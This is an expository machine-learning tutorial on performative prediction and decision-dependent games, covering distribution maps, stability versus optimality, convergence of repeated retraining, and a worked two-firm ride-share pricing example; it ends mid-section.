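# Performative Prediction and Decision-Dependent Games: Learning When Several Players' Decisions Change the Data

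## Background: one learner whose predictions change its data

Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory that studies models whose deployment changes the data later used to evaluate and retrain them. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, a video that a recommendation system ranks highly gets more clicks because of its rank. Decision-dependent games are the same problem with several organisations, each choosing a model, a price or a rule that can affect everyone's data. Researchers set out the theory for one organisation in 2020 and extended it to several around 2022.

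*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation service that recommends the fastest route to people leaving a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, so the service recommends a small cross-country road that looks faster. So many drivers follow the recommendation that the small road jams. The forecast was right for the traffic at the time the service computed it, but the drivers' response changed the traffic and made the forecast wrong.

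Suppose, for example, that the service publishes a forecast of $x$ minutes for one road, and a higher forecast keeps drivers away, so that the trip then takes $45 - 0.5x$ minutes on average, plus random noise. A forecast of 20 attracts drivers, and the trip takes 35 minutes on average. The service corrects its forecast to 35, drivers stay away, and the average falls to 27.5. The next two corrections lead to average trip times of 31.25 and 29.375 minutes. The forecasts converge to 30, the only forecast that equals the average trip time it produces.

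This cannot happen in ordinary supervised learning, where the learner has examples from one fixed distribution and picks the model with the smallest average error on that distribution. More data then gives a better estimate of the same target. In the traffic example, more data collected under a forecast of 20 would only give a more precise estimate of the 35-minute trip time under that forecast, and 35 is the wrong number to publish.

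Some experimental evidence suggests that people react in this way, and that they overreact. In *Volatile Decision Dynamics*, Helbing, Schönhof and Kern had nine people choose repeatedly between two alternatives whose payoffs fell as more people chose them, as travel speeds do on a crowded road. With six people on the first alternative and three on the second, everybody earned the same and nobody could gain by switching. Players kept switching anyway, and usually more of them switched than was needed to correct the imbalance. Individual recommendations reduced the overreaction more than any other information tested, although players were less likely to follow a recommendation to switch once the recommendations had become unreliable. A laboratory experiment with nine people can't establish how large the effect is on a real road network.

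### Where the idea comes from

Economists worried about this long before machine learning. In their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023, published in *Statistical Science* in 2025), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani gave a formal reply for prices in 1954, and Herbert Simon gave one for elections the same year. Let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows when the forecast $\hat y$ is published, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If $R$ is continuous, its graph runs from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge without a break, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, where the outcome equals the forecast. A self-consistent forecast therefore exists. The argument doesn't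 show how to find it, and it fails if $R$ jumps.

Transport engineers reached the same condition independently of machine learning. *Consistent Anticipatory Route Guidance* (Bottom, 2000) calls guidance consistent when the forecasts behind it still hold after drivers react to it. Bottom formulated this as a fixed-point problem and searched for the fixed points in a traffic simulator.

The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it refers to utterances that do something instead of describing something. For example, a person who says "I promise" has thereby promised. Economic sociologists applied the idea to financial models, and Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, recall Donald MacKenzie's image of such models as engines that drive markets rather than cameras that record them. Kehrenberg and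 colleagues resist treating all performative effects as instances of Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The traffic case supports their view, since the drivers are only trying to get home, not to game the prediction.

A third strand comes from operations research, where the subject is called decision-dependent uncertainty. A decision can affect when an unknown quantity is revealed, or it can change the probabilities themselves. Most of the older literature concerns timing, according to *Decision Programming for Multi-Stage Optimization under Uncertainty* (2019); a typical problem is when to exploit an oil well, assuming that the timing doesn't affect how much oil is recoverable. The review in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) credits Jonsbråten and colleagues, in 1998, with the first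 study of stochastic programs whose scenario probabilities depend on the decision. Work in this tradition relies on knowing the form of the dependence. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao, in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020), name this as the main difference from the newer work, which assumes little more than that the data change gradually as the decision changes. Strategic classification, in which people alter their features to get a favourable decision, most directly prompted the newer work.

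### The framework

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the feedback into the standard formulation of learning by changing one thing. Let $x$ be the learner's decision (the parameters of a model, or simply a published number), let $z$ be a data point, and let the loss $\ell(x,z)$ measure how badly $x$ does on $z$. The expected loss is the average of $\ell(x,z)$ over the distribution of $z$. Supervised learning holds that distribution fixed. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map $\mathcal D(\cdot)$, a rule that assigns to each decision $x$ the distribution $\mathcal D(x)$ of the data after deployment. The quantity a learner would like to make small is then the performative risk,

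$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(x)}\,\ell(x,z),$$

where $\mathbb E$ denotes the average. The decision enters twice, once through the loss and once through the data. The map has no memory: deploying the same $x$ always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before. Real populations often take time to react, and later extensions drop this assumption.

Usually the learner does not know $\mathcal D(\cdot)$ and can only see the data that its current decision produces. The common response in practice is repeated retraining, in which the learner fits the best decision to the latest data, deploys it, collects new data and fits again:

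$$x^{t+1}=\arg\min_{x}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(x^t)}\,\ell(x,z).$$

A decision $x^*$ is performatively stable if it minimises the expected loss over data from $\mathcal D(x^*)$, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. The forecast of 30 minutes is stable. A decision is performatively optimal if it minimises $\mathrm{PR}$, which accounts for how the data change with the decision.

The stable and optimal decisions can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The learner chooses $x$ and forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12+xs$. The coin then lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\mu s+\varepsilon x s$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback. Under squared error, the stable decision is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=\varepsilon=0.2$, the stable decision is 0.25. When $s=+1$,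 the learner then forecasts heads with probability 75%, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal decision is about 0.33, which gives a forecast of about 83% when heads comes up about 77% of the time. This forecast is miscalibrated but has a lower expected loss (0.183 against 0.188), because the larger $x$ makes the coin's outcome more certain and therefore easier to forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects by splitting the performative risk around whatever decision $y$ is currently deployed:

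$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(y)}\ell(x,z)+\Big(\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(x)}\ell(x,z)-\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(y)}\ell(x,z)\Big).$$

A learner can lower the first term by fitting present conditions well, which is called learning, or lower the bracketed term by shifting the population to one where its loss is lower, which is called steering. Retraining relies only on learning. In the traffic example, steering gains nothing because the forecast changes the average travel time but not the noise, so a forecast of 30 minutes is both stable and optimal.

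Stability has a large practical advantage because the learner can check it. The learner collects data under the current deployment, refits, and sees whether the model changes. The same data do not show how any other model would perform once deployed, so the learner cannot use them to confirm that a model is optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the data contradicts the model even though a better one may exist.

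### Three constants

Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers: the curvature of the loss, $\alpha$; the response of player $i$'s gradient to data, $\beta_i$; and the sensitivity of player $i$'s data, $\gamma_i$. With a single learner, the subscript drops out. This notation follows *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022), which extended the framework to several players. Perdomo and colleagues instead write $\gamma$ for curvature and $\varepsilon$ for sensitivity, and Anagnostides and colleagues write $L$ for sensitivity.

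**Curvature, $\alpha$.** The gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each adjustable number in $x$. At a minimum inside the allowed range, every slope of the expected loss is zero. A loss is $\alpha$-strongly convex if it always lies above its tangent by at least a parabola of curvature $\alpha$:

$$\ell(x',z)\;\ge\;\ell(x,z)+\nabla_x\ell(x,z)^\top(x'-x)+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|x'-x\|^2 .$$

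In one dimension, this means the slope rises by at least $\alpha$ for every unit increase in $x$. A large $\alpha$ gives a steep bowl, and tilting it moves its lowest point only a little.

**Response of the gradient to data, $\beta$.** If a data point moves by one unit, the gradient changes by at most $\beta$:

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(x,z)-\nabla_x\ell(x,z')\|\le\beta\|z-z'\|.$$

**Sensitivity, $\gamma$.** Measuring how far the data move requires a distance between distributions, and the theory uses the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$, also known as the earth mover's distance. Picture one distribution as a heap of sand and the other as the shape the heap should take; $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel. For two distributions that each sit on a single point it is the distance between the points, and for a distribution and a copy of it shifted by $c$ it is the size of $c$.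 An equivalent definition takes all functions whose slope never exceeds 1 and asks how far the average of such a function can differ between the two distributions. Proofs use this second form, because it turns a bound on $W_1$ directly into a bound on the average gradient. The distribution map has sensitivity $\gamma$ if

$$W_1\big(\mathcal D(x),\mathcal D(x')\big)\le\gamma\,\|x-x'\|\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

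A sensitivity of zero brings back ordinary supervised learning.

For the traffic forecast with loss $\tfrac12(x-z)^2$, the gradient is $x-z$, so $\alpha=\beta=1$. One extra minute in the forecast shifts travel times by half a minute, so $\gamma=0.5$.

### When retraining settles

Suppose the learner changes its deployed decision by one unit. The data move by at most $\gamma$. The slope of the expected loss at the old best decision, which was zero, therefore changes by at most $\beta\gamma$. The learner now has to move until the slope is zero again, and since the slope changes by at least $\alpha$ per unit, a move of $\beta\gamma/\alpha$ is enough. This ratio is the feedback constant

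$$\rho=\frac{\beta\gamma}{\alpha}.$$

The constant $\rho$ bounds how much of a change in one deployment carries over to the next. The values of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ mean little separately because they depend on the units of the data and the scale of the loss. Recording travel times in seconds instead of minutes multiplies $\gamma$ by 60 and divides $\beta$ by 60, and multiplying the loss by ten multiplies both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by ten, but $\rho$ stays the same in both cases.

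Perdomo and colleagues proved that if $\rho<1$ there is exactly one stable point $x^*$, and that retraining from any starting point $x^0$ satisfies

$$\|x^{t}-x^*\|\le\rho^{\,t}\,\|x^0-x^*\|.$$

The proof shows that one round of retraining shrinks the distance between any two decisions to at most $\rho$ times what it was. Retraining therefore has a single fixed point, and repeated retraining converges to it, by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

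Mathematicians call this linear convergence, which means that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. In the traffic example $\rho=0.5$, and the error halved each time. The guarantee weakens as $\rho$ approaches 1. To be sure of cutting the error by a factor of a thousand takes 10 rounds at $\rho=0.5$ and 66 rounds at $\rho=0.9$. For a model retrained every month, 66 rounds take five and a half years.

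The condition is sufficient, but it may be stricter than a particular system needs, since all three constants describe the worst case over all decisions. It cannot be relaxed in general, because Perdomo and colleagues constructed examples in which retraining never settles once any one of the assumptions fails. In their example for curvature, the loss is $\beta xz$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, and the data sit at the single point $z=\gamma x$. The loss is linear in $x$, so the best response to any positive $x$ is $-1$ and the best response to any negative $x$ is $+1$, and retraining jumps between the two ends forever, however small $\gamma$ is. In supervised learning, a merely convex loss slows the learner down but still leads to the right answer, whereas here it can prevent retraining from settling at all.

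The assumption of gradual change can fail too. Schools in Wisconsin assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the actual chance jumps at that cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes such thresholds as a common case that the Lipschitz condition (the bound by $\gamma$) excludes.

### The present state of the one-learner theory

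Full retraining on an entire distribution is an idealisation, and much of the work since 2020 replaces it with algorithms a learner can run. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the condition $\rho<1$ carries over to these algorithms. A learner that takes one suitably small gradient step per deployment still converges linearly, though more slowly, and a learner that sees a single data point per deployment has an expected squared error that falls in proportion to $1/t$. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao give what seems the clearest explanation, which is that such an algorithm behaves like the ordinary algorithm running on the fixed distribution $\mathcal D(x^*)$, which the learner has never seen, plus an error that shrinks in proportion to the distance from $x^*$. The learner can also choose how often to deploy. Deploying after every sample works well when the feedback is weak. Gathering many samples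 between deployments converges faster when the feedback is strong, and it needs fewer deployments but more data.

Khorsandi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that $\rho^t$ is the best rate plain retraining can achieve under these assumptions. They also showed that retraining can converge faster if it reuses data from earlier deployments instead of using only the latest batch.

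If the loss changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in the data, every stable point lies within $2L_z\gamma/\alpha$ of every optimal point, so a learner that retrains to a stable point loses little when feedback is weak. Under stronger feedback it may lose a lot, and optimal points are much harder to find. The performative risk can curve downwards even when the loss is strongly convex and $\rho<1$, so a method that follows the local slope may end up at a poor solution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two approaches. One is to explore the range of decisions systematically, since each deployment reveals a whole distribution and not just a score. The other is to fit an explicit model of how the data respond, which needs far fewer samples but leaves an error that no amount of data can remove if the model is wrong.

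*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) drops the smoothness assumption when predictions affect only people's outcomes and not their features. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a central limit theorem for performative prediction, which lets analysts put confidence intervals around their estimates. When $\rho$ is above 1, finding a stable point can be computationally intractable even for quadratic losses.

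All of these results concern a single learner acting on a population. Morgenstern already noticed that a monopoly forecast has different effects from one of several competing forecasts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner study this difference using performative power, the largest average change that a firm can cause in the data of the people who deal with it. In a simple model, performative power is greatest for a monopolist and zero for two firms whose services are perfect substitutes. Most markets lie between these extremes. In an example from Narang and colleagues, several mapping services forecast travel times on the same roads, and the times each service records depend on all the published forecasts, not just its own.

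## Writing the situation down as a game

Each of these mapping services has a learning problem that depends on the other services' forecasts, so Narang and colleagues write the whole situation as one game. The framework first appeared in a conference paper, *Learning in Stochastic Monotone Games with Decision-Dependent Data* (2022), and the full version followed in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Setting up such a game takes four steps.

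1. List the players. A player is an organisation or algorithm that chooses something, such as a mapping service or a university. The drivers and applicants who react are not players, and their behaviour goes into the data.
2. For each player $i$, write down its decision $x_i$ and the set $\mathcal X_i$ of decisions open to it. The joint decision is $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and $x_{-i}$ stands for everybody's decision except player $i$'s.
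3. For each player, write down what a data point $z_i$ is and how its distribution depends on the joint decision. This dependence is the distribution map $\mathcal D_i(x)$.
4. For each player, write down a loss $\ell_i(x,z_i)$, which is small when the player has done well on that data point.

Player $i$ wants to make its expected loss

$$\mathcal L_i(x)=\mathbb E_{z_i\sim\mathcal D_i(x)}\,\ell_i(x,z_i)$$

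as small as possible, but it controls only its own part $x_i$ of the joint decision. With a single player, $\mathcal L_i$ is the performative risk. Narang and colleagues motivate the framework with three cases:

| Case | Decision $x_i$ | Data $z_i$ | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel-time apps | a rule for recommending routes | travel times on each road segment | accurate forecasts |
| University admissions | a rule for classifying applicants | the applications the university receives | accepting qualified candidates |
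| Ride-share pricing | prices at each location | demand for rides at each location | high revenue |

It is usually better to let $x_i$ be what people see, such as the price shown to passengers or the travel time shown to drivers, than a model's internal parameters. Formally, $\mathcal D_i$ takes the exact decision as its input, so if $x_i$ is the parameters, two pricing models with different parameters and identical prices could lead to different demand. Kehrenberg and colleagues quote a remark by Izzo and colleagues that people would react to a model's parameters only if most people were data scientists. Using what people see also tends to leave fewer numbers to estimate.

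### Coupling through the data and through the losses

A competitor's decision can affect player $i$ by changing the distribution of player $i$'s data, since $\mathcal D_i$ depends on all of $x$ (coupling through the data). It can also enter player $i$'s loss directly (coupling through the loss). For example, a ride-share platform's data change when passengers leave for a cheaper rival. If the platform promises to match any lower price, it earns the lower of the two prices on each ride, so the rival's price enters its loss directly, and being undercut reduces its income even if it keeps every passenger.

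Narang and colleagues call a game separable if each player's loss depends only on that player's own decision and data, so that $\ell_i(x,z_i)=\ell_i(x_i,z_i)$. They expect most practical games to be separable, including the three in the table. The expected loss $\mathcal L_i$ still depends on everybody's decisions, because the data do. In a separable game, a player who refits on data it has already collected faces an ordinary one-learner problem. Otherwise, the players' best decisions depend on each other even when the data stay fixed, so each round of retraining is itself a game.

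The kind of coupling a game has depends partly on what the analyst counts as data. A platform that knew the demand formula could put it into the loss and treat only the random noise as data. The noise has a fixed distribution, so the competitor's price would enter through the loss alone. Every joint decision would have the same expected losses, but retraining would behave differently because it holds the data fixed. A platform that retrains on recorded demand ignores the effect of its own price on demand, while a platform that retrains on the noise accounts for it. So $z_i$ should be whatever the organisation records and refits on.

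### Shared or separate data

Travel-time apps all observe the same traffic, so $\mathcal D_i$ is the same map for every app. A liberal arts college and an engineering school attract different applicants, even though many students apply to both, so their maps differ. Kehrenberg and colleagues use banks to illustrate both cases. Banks may compete for one pool of customers, or each may have its own customers who also consider what the other banks do.

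Narang and colleagues allow a separate map for each player, while Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, use one shared distribution with separable losses. A single shared map can still represent separate maps if $z$ contains everyone's data and each player's loss uses only that player's part of it. Mahrous and Di Pietro use this construction when they compare their convergence condition with the earlier one.

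The choice therefore affects measurement more than generality. If the players share the same data, they have only one map to estimate, and any of them can do it. Separate maps give each player its own sensitivity $\gamma_i$ and seem safer when in doubt. Even travel-time apps may record only their own users' trips, and an app popular with commuters will then record different traffic from one popular with lorry drivers. Separate maps also make it easy to specify that some players don't affect each other. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version by Wang and colleagues in which the players form a network and only neighbours influence each other's data.

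### A linear shift or a model of individuals

The simplest useful distribution map takes a fixed base distribution $\mathcal P_i$ and shifts it in proportion to the decisions:

$$z_i=\zeta_i+A_ix_i+A_{-i}x_{-i},\qquad \zeta_i\sim\mathcal P_i.$$

Here $\zeta_i$ is the data point that player $i$ would have seen if every decision had been zero. The influence matrix $A_i$ gives the effect of player $i$'s own decision on that data, and $A_{-i}$ gives the effect of the other players' decisions. For a platform that sets prices in eleven locations, $A_i$ is an 11-by-11 table whose off-diagonal entries measure how much a higher price in one location changes demand in another.

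This model separates a player's own influence from its competitors' influence, and it has few numbers to estimate. The base can be as complicated as the data require. In an election example from Narang and colleagues, two platforms forecast the vote margin, and the margin before any forecast is an arbitrary function of features such as past polling averages. But the players' decisions must move every data point by the same amount, so they can change the average of the data but not its spread or shape. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a wider class, the location-scale families, in which the spread can change too.

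The alternative is to start from what individuals want. In strategic classification, a person with features $z$ reports new features $z'$, chosen to maximise the benefit of a good score minus the cost of the change. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a linear score and a quadratic cost lead to a linear shift. Their calculation is for one institution, but it extends easily. Suppose an applicant sends the same application to two universities. University $j$ gives it the score $x_j^\top z'$, a point from university $j$ is worth $v_j$ to the applicant, and the change costs $\tfrac c2\|z'-z\|^2$. The applicant maximises

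$$v_1x_1^\top z'+v_2x_2^\top z'-\tfrac c2\|z'-z\|^2,$$

and setting the gradient to zero gives

$$z'=z+\tfrac{v_1}{c}\,x_1+\tfrac{v_2}{c}\,x_2 .$$

For university 1, each feature therefore moves by $v_1/c$ per unit of weight that university 1 puts on it and by $v_2/c$ per unit of weight that the other university puts on it. The shift is large when features are easy to change. The label stays the same because changing the features does not change whether the applicant is qualified.

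The result is different if applicants care about being accepted and not about their score. Suppose acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility and raising the application by a distance $d$ subtracts $cd^2/2$. Raising it is then worthwhile only if $d\le\sqrt{2/c}$. Applicants within that distance below the cutoff move up to it and everyone else stays put, so the population doesn't shift by a single amount. If many applicants have identical features, a small change in the cutoff can change what all of them do at once. The map is then discontinuous, which is the difficulty with cutoffs that Farina and Perdomo describe.

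Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe a rule by Mofakhami and colleagues in which only rejected applicants change their applications, by copying some values from other applicants chosen at random. This avoids the unrealistic applications that a mechanical shift can produce.

For prices, where a firm mostly sees total demand, the linear shift is a reasonable first choice as long as prices stay near those already tried. The case for modelling individuals is stronger for admissions, because such a model can predict the response to a rule not yet deployed and can account for features that people cannot change, such as date of birth. But it depends on knowing what people want and how much effort or money it takes them to change, and there is little evidence on either. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world,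 and most experiments add an invented response to a real dataset.

### Visible or hidden competitors

Narang and colleagues assume that every player knows the other players' decisions. They argue that if the population can respond to a decision, competitors can too, so the decision is effectively public. *Solving Decision-Dependent Games by Learning from Feedback* (Wood, Zamzam and Dall'Anese, 2023) makes a similar assumption for companies that run electric vehicle charging stations, since anyone can read the prices there.

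The argument is convincing for posted prices but weaker for the other two cases. An applicant learns whether a university accepted them, and a driver sees a forecast for one trip, but neither needs to know the rule behind the decision or forecast. Kehrenberg and colleagues expect most institutions to keep their models private. Ride-share platforms are in between, because a platform can request quotes from its rival's app but can't see how the rival calculates them.

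Whether a player needs to observe its competitors' decisions depends on what it wants to do. In a separable game, it can retrain without observing them, because their influence reaches it through its own data. To estimate $A_{-i}$, however, it needs a record of their decisions. It may also need one to estimate its own influence. If a rival always copies a platform's price, the platform's demand data show only the combined effect of both prices. A player that can't observe its competitors can treat their influence as part of the base distribution, but this works only while their decisions stay the same.

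### What the model leaves out

People who respond to the players' decisions are also in a Stackelberg game with those players, in which a leader commits to a decision and followers respond. Narang and colleagues represent this game only through the maps $\mathcal D_i$ and leave a fuller treatment to future work. This simplification loses little if each person responds independently, but more if people's best responses depend on what others do.

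*Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from university admissions. If a university rewards applicants for the number of books in their parents' home, one family can cheaply fill an attic with books, but if every family does this, the price of books rises. A few students may exaggerate their class rank unnoticed, but if many claim to be top of the class, the university may start auditing applications. The paper therefore models the applicants as players in a second game, in which each applicant's manipulation can harm the others.

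A distribution map exists only if this second game has one predictable outcome for each joint decision. Hossain and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium if the cost of manipulation is quadratic, the harm between any two applicants is symmetric, and each applicant's total harm is smooth and convex. If there are several equilibria, one classifier can lead to several sets of applications, so $\mathcal D_i(x)$ is not well defined. Hossain and colleagues then judge a classifier by its worst equilibrium.

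Even when the map is well defined, the players' loss functions leave out the welfare of the people who supply the data unless an analyst includes it. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that avoid a shared loss only if enough members pay to contribute. A forecaster publishes a prediction of what each member will do. Suppose that everybody trusts the forecast and that avoiding the loss takes at least two contributors. If the forecast is that nobody will contribute, nobody does, because one contribution alone would be wasted. If the forecast names exactly as many contributors as the group needs, those members contribute, because each of them is now indispensable. Both forecasts are accurate, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the one that avoids the shared loss. Góis and colleagues prove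 that when everyone belongs to a single group, retraining for accuracy leads with high probability to the shared loss.

As in the one-learner framework, the maps also have no memory.

### A running example with two firms

Suppose two ride-share firms each choose one number, a mark-up $x_i$ in dollars over the cost of providing a ride. The data point $z_i$ is the demand for firm $i$'s rides, in thousands per day:

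$$z_1=\zeta_1-0.4\,x_1+0.2\,x_2,\qquad z_2=\zeta_2-0.4\,x_2+0.2\,x_1,\qquad \mathbb E\,\zeta_i=10.$$

Each firm's loss is

$$\ell_i(x_i,z_i)=-z_ix_i+\tfrac12x_i^2 .$$

This is the ride-share example from Narang and colleagues, with one location and numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. The game is separable, its data are separate, and its distribution maps are linear shifts.

The 10 is each firm's mean demand when both firms sell at cost. The $-0.4$ is the influence matrix $A_i$, which is a single number here. A firm that raises its own mark-up by one dollar loses 400 rides a day. The $0.2$ is $A_{-i}$. When one firm adds a dollar, its rival gains 200 rides a day, so half of the lost rides go to the rival and the other half leave the market. If both firms add a dollar, each loses 200 rides a day. Mean demand could become negative at very high mark-ups, so both mark-ups are limited to between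 0 and 25 dollars in this example.

The term $-z_ix_i$ is the negative of the firm's profit, in thousands of dollars a day. Narang and colleagues measure $x_i$ from a nominal price, which leaves out the income a firm earns at that price, even though this income also changes with demand. Measuring $x_i$ from cost avoids this omission.

The term $\tfrac12x_i^2$ penalizes large mark-ups and can be thought of as lost goodwill. It also gives the loss its curvature, $\alpha=1$. Without it, the loss of a firm that took demand as given would fall linearly as the mark-up rose, so the firm would always choose the highest mark-up allowed. Because the loss is linear in $z_i$, the expected loss depends only on mean demand. Random variation around that mean makes the firms' estimates less precise but doesn't change which decisions are best.

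Suppose both firms start with a mark-up of 5. Each has a mean demand of 9 and an expected loss of $-45+12.5=-32.5$. Firm 1 then raises its mark-up to 6. Its mean demand falls to 8.6 and its expected loss becomes $-51.6+18=-33.6$, a gain of 1.1. Firm 2 has changed nothing, but its mean demand rises to 9.2 and its expected loss improves to $-33.5$. If firm 1 had calculated the effect from its old data, with demand fixed at 9, it would have predicted an expected loss of $-36$, a gain of 3.5.

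## Choosing which equilibrium to aim for

When firm 1 raised its mark-up from 5 to 6, it predicted a gain of 3.5 but got 1.1, because the increase reduced its own demand. If both firms keep ignoring this effect, they settle at one pair of prices, and if both anticipate it, they settle at another. If they acted as a single firm, they would choose a third pair. Different algorithms lead to different outcomes, so an analyst has to decide which outcome to aim for before picking an algorithm.

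### Three definitions

A joint decision $x^*$ is a performatively stable equilibrium if each player's decision is the best one for the data that $x^*$ produces:

$$\mathbb E^*\,\ell_i(x^*,z_i)\;\le\;\mathbb E^*\,\ell_i(u,\,x_{-i}^*,\,z_i)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } u\in\mathcal X_i.$$

Here $\mathbb E^*$ is the average over data from $\mathcal D_i(x^*)$, a distribution that stays fixed while player $i$ considers alternatives. Narang and colleagues describe a stable equilibrium as the Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game with these fixed distributions. For separable losses, Mahrous and Di Pietro define it as a joint decision that stays the same when all players retrain at once.

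In a Nash equilibrium of the full game, no player gains by changing its decision alone, counting the effect of the change on its own data:

$$\mathcal L_i(x^*)\;\le\;\mathcal L_i(u,\,x_{-i}^*)\quad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } u\in\mathcal X_i.$$

Now the data move as the player considers alternatives, and only the competitors' decisions stay fixed.

The joint optimum is the joint decision that minimises the sum of the players' expected losses, $\sum_i\mathcal L_i(x)$. With a single player, the Nash equilibrium and the joint optimum are both the performatively optimal decision, so the one-learner theory has two targets instead of three.

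### Splitting the gradient

Differentiating player $i$'s expected loss first through the loss function and then through the distribution gives two terms, which Narang and colleagues call $P_i$ and $Q_i$:

$$\nabla_i\mathcal L_i(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb E\,\nabla_i\ell_i(x,z_i)}_{P_i}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac{d}{du}\,\mathbb E_{z_i\sim\mathcal D_i(u,\,x_{-i})}\,\ell_i(x,z_i)\Big|_{u=x_i}}_{Q_i}.$$

The average in $P_i$ is over data from $\mathcal D_i(x)$, so $P_i$ is the slope of a player's loss when the player refits on data it already has. $Q_i$ is the additional slope that comes from the player's decision moving the data. When the data shift linearly with the decisions, $Q_i$ equals $A_i^\top\,\mathbb E\,\nabla_{z_i}\ell_i(x,z_i)$, which multiplies how much the player's decision moves the data by how much the loss changes when the data move.

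If the losses are convex, a joint decision inside the allowed range is stable exactly when $P_i=0$ for every player, and it is a Nash equilibrium only if $P_i+Q_i=0$ for every player. The Nash condition may not be sufficient, because $\mathcal L_i$, like the performative risk of a single learner, can curve downwards, so a zero slope can mark a maximum.

The joint optimum requires $P_i+Q_i+R_i=0$, where the third term, $R_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\nabla_i\mathcal L_j(x)$, is the effect of player $i$'s decision on the other players' losses.

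In the running example the three terms are

$$P_i=x_i-\mathbb E z_i,\qquad Q_i=0.4\,x_i,\qquad R_i=-0.2\,x_j .$$

When both mark-ups are 5, they equal $-4$, $2$ and $-1$. A negative slope means a higher mark-up lowers the loss, so firm 1's old data suggested that raising its price would lower its loss at a rate of 4 per dollar. Its loss would actually fall at a rate of 2 per dollar, and firm 2's at a rate of 1.

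### Solving the running example

The firms are identical and each set of equations has a single solution, so both firms choose the same mark-up $x$. Mean demand is then $10-0.2x$ for each, and the conditions become

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{stable:}\quad & x-(10-0.2x)=0, && x=10/1.2,\\
\text{Nash:}\quad & x-(10-0.2x)+0.4x=0, && x=10/1.6,\\
\text{joint optimum:}\quad & x-(10-0.2x)+0.4x-0.2x=0, && x=10/1.4 .
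\end{aligned}$$

Substituting each mark-up into the expected loss, which is $-10x+0.7x^2$ when both firms charge $x$, gives the last column of the table.

| Target | Mark-up (dollars) | Mean demand per firm (thousand rides a day) | Expected loss per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | 8.33 | 8.33 | −34.72 |
| Nash equilibrium | 6.25 | 8.75 | −35.16 |
| Joint optimum | 7.14 | 8.57 | −35.71 |

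The stable price is the highest of the three because each firm takes demand as given. At a mark-up of 8.33 dollars, a firm sees 8,333 rides a day. By its calculation, one more dollar would bring in 8.33 thousand dollars a day and cost the same amount in goodwill, so it has no reason to change its price. It ignores the 400 rides a day that the extra dollar would drive away, each worth 8.33 dollars, for a further loss of 3.33 thousand. At the Nash price, the gain equals the full cost, since an extra dollar brings in 8.75 thousand dollars a day and costs 6.25 thousand in goodwill and 2.5 thousand in lost rides.

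A higher price makes the data worse for the firm, so $Q_i$ is positive here and a firm that ignores its influence overprices. When a larger decision makes the data better for the player, a player that ignores its influence chooses too small a value. In the biased coin example, the stable decision is 0.25 and the optimal one is 0.33.

### How bad a stable point can be

In the running example, settling at the stable price instead of the Nash price costs each firm about 1% of its result. The gap can be far larger. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, built a one-learner problem in which the stable point is the worst decision available. The loss is $-\beta xz+\tfrac{\alpha}{2}x^2$, which has the same form as the loss in the running example, and the data sit at the single point $z=\gamma x$. With $z$ held fixed, the best decision is $\beta z/\alpha$, so each round of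 retraining multiplies $x$ by the feedback constant $\rho=\beta\gamma/\alpha$. If $\rho<1$, the decision converges to the stable point at 0. The performative risk, however, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\alpha\left(\tfrac12-\rho\right)x^2,$$

which has its maximum at 0 whenever $\rho>\tfrac12$.

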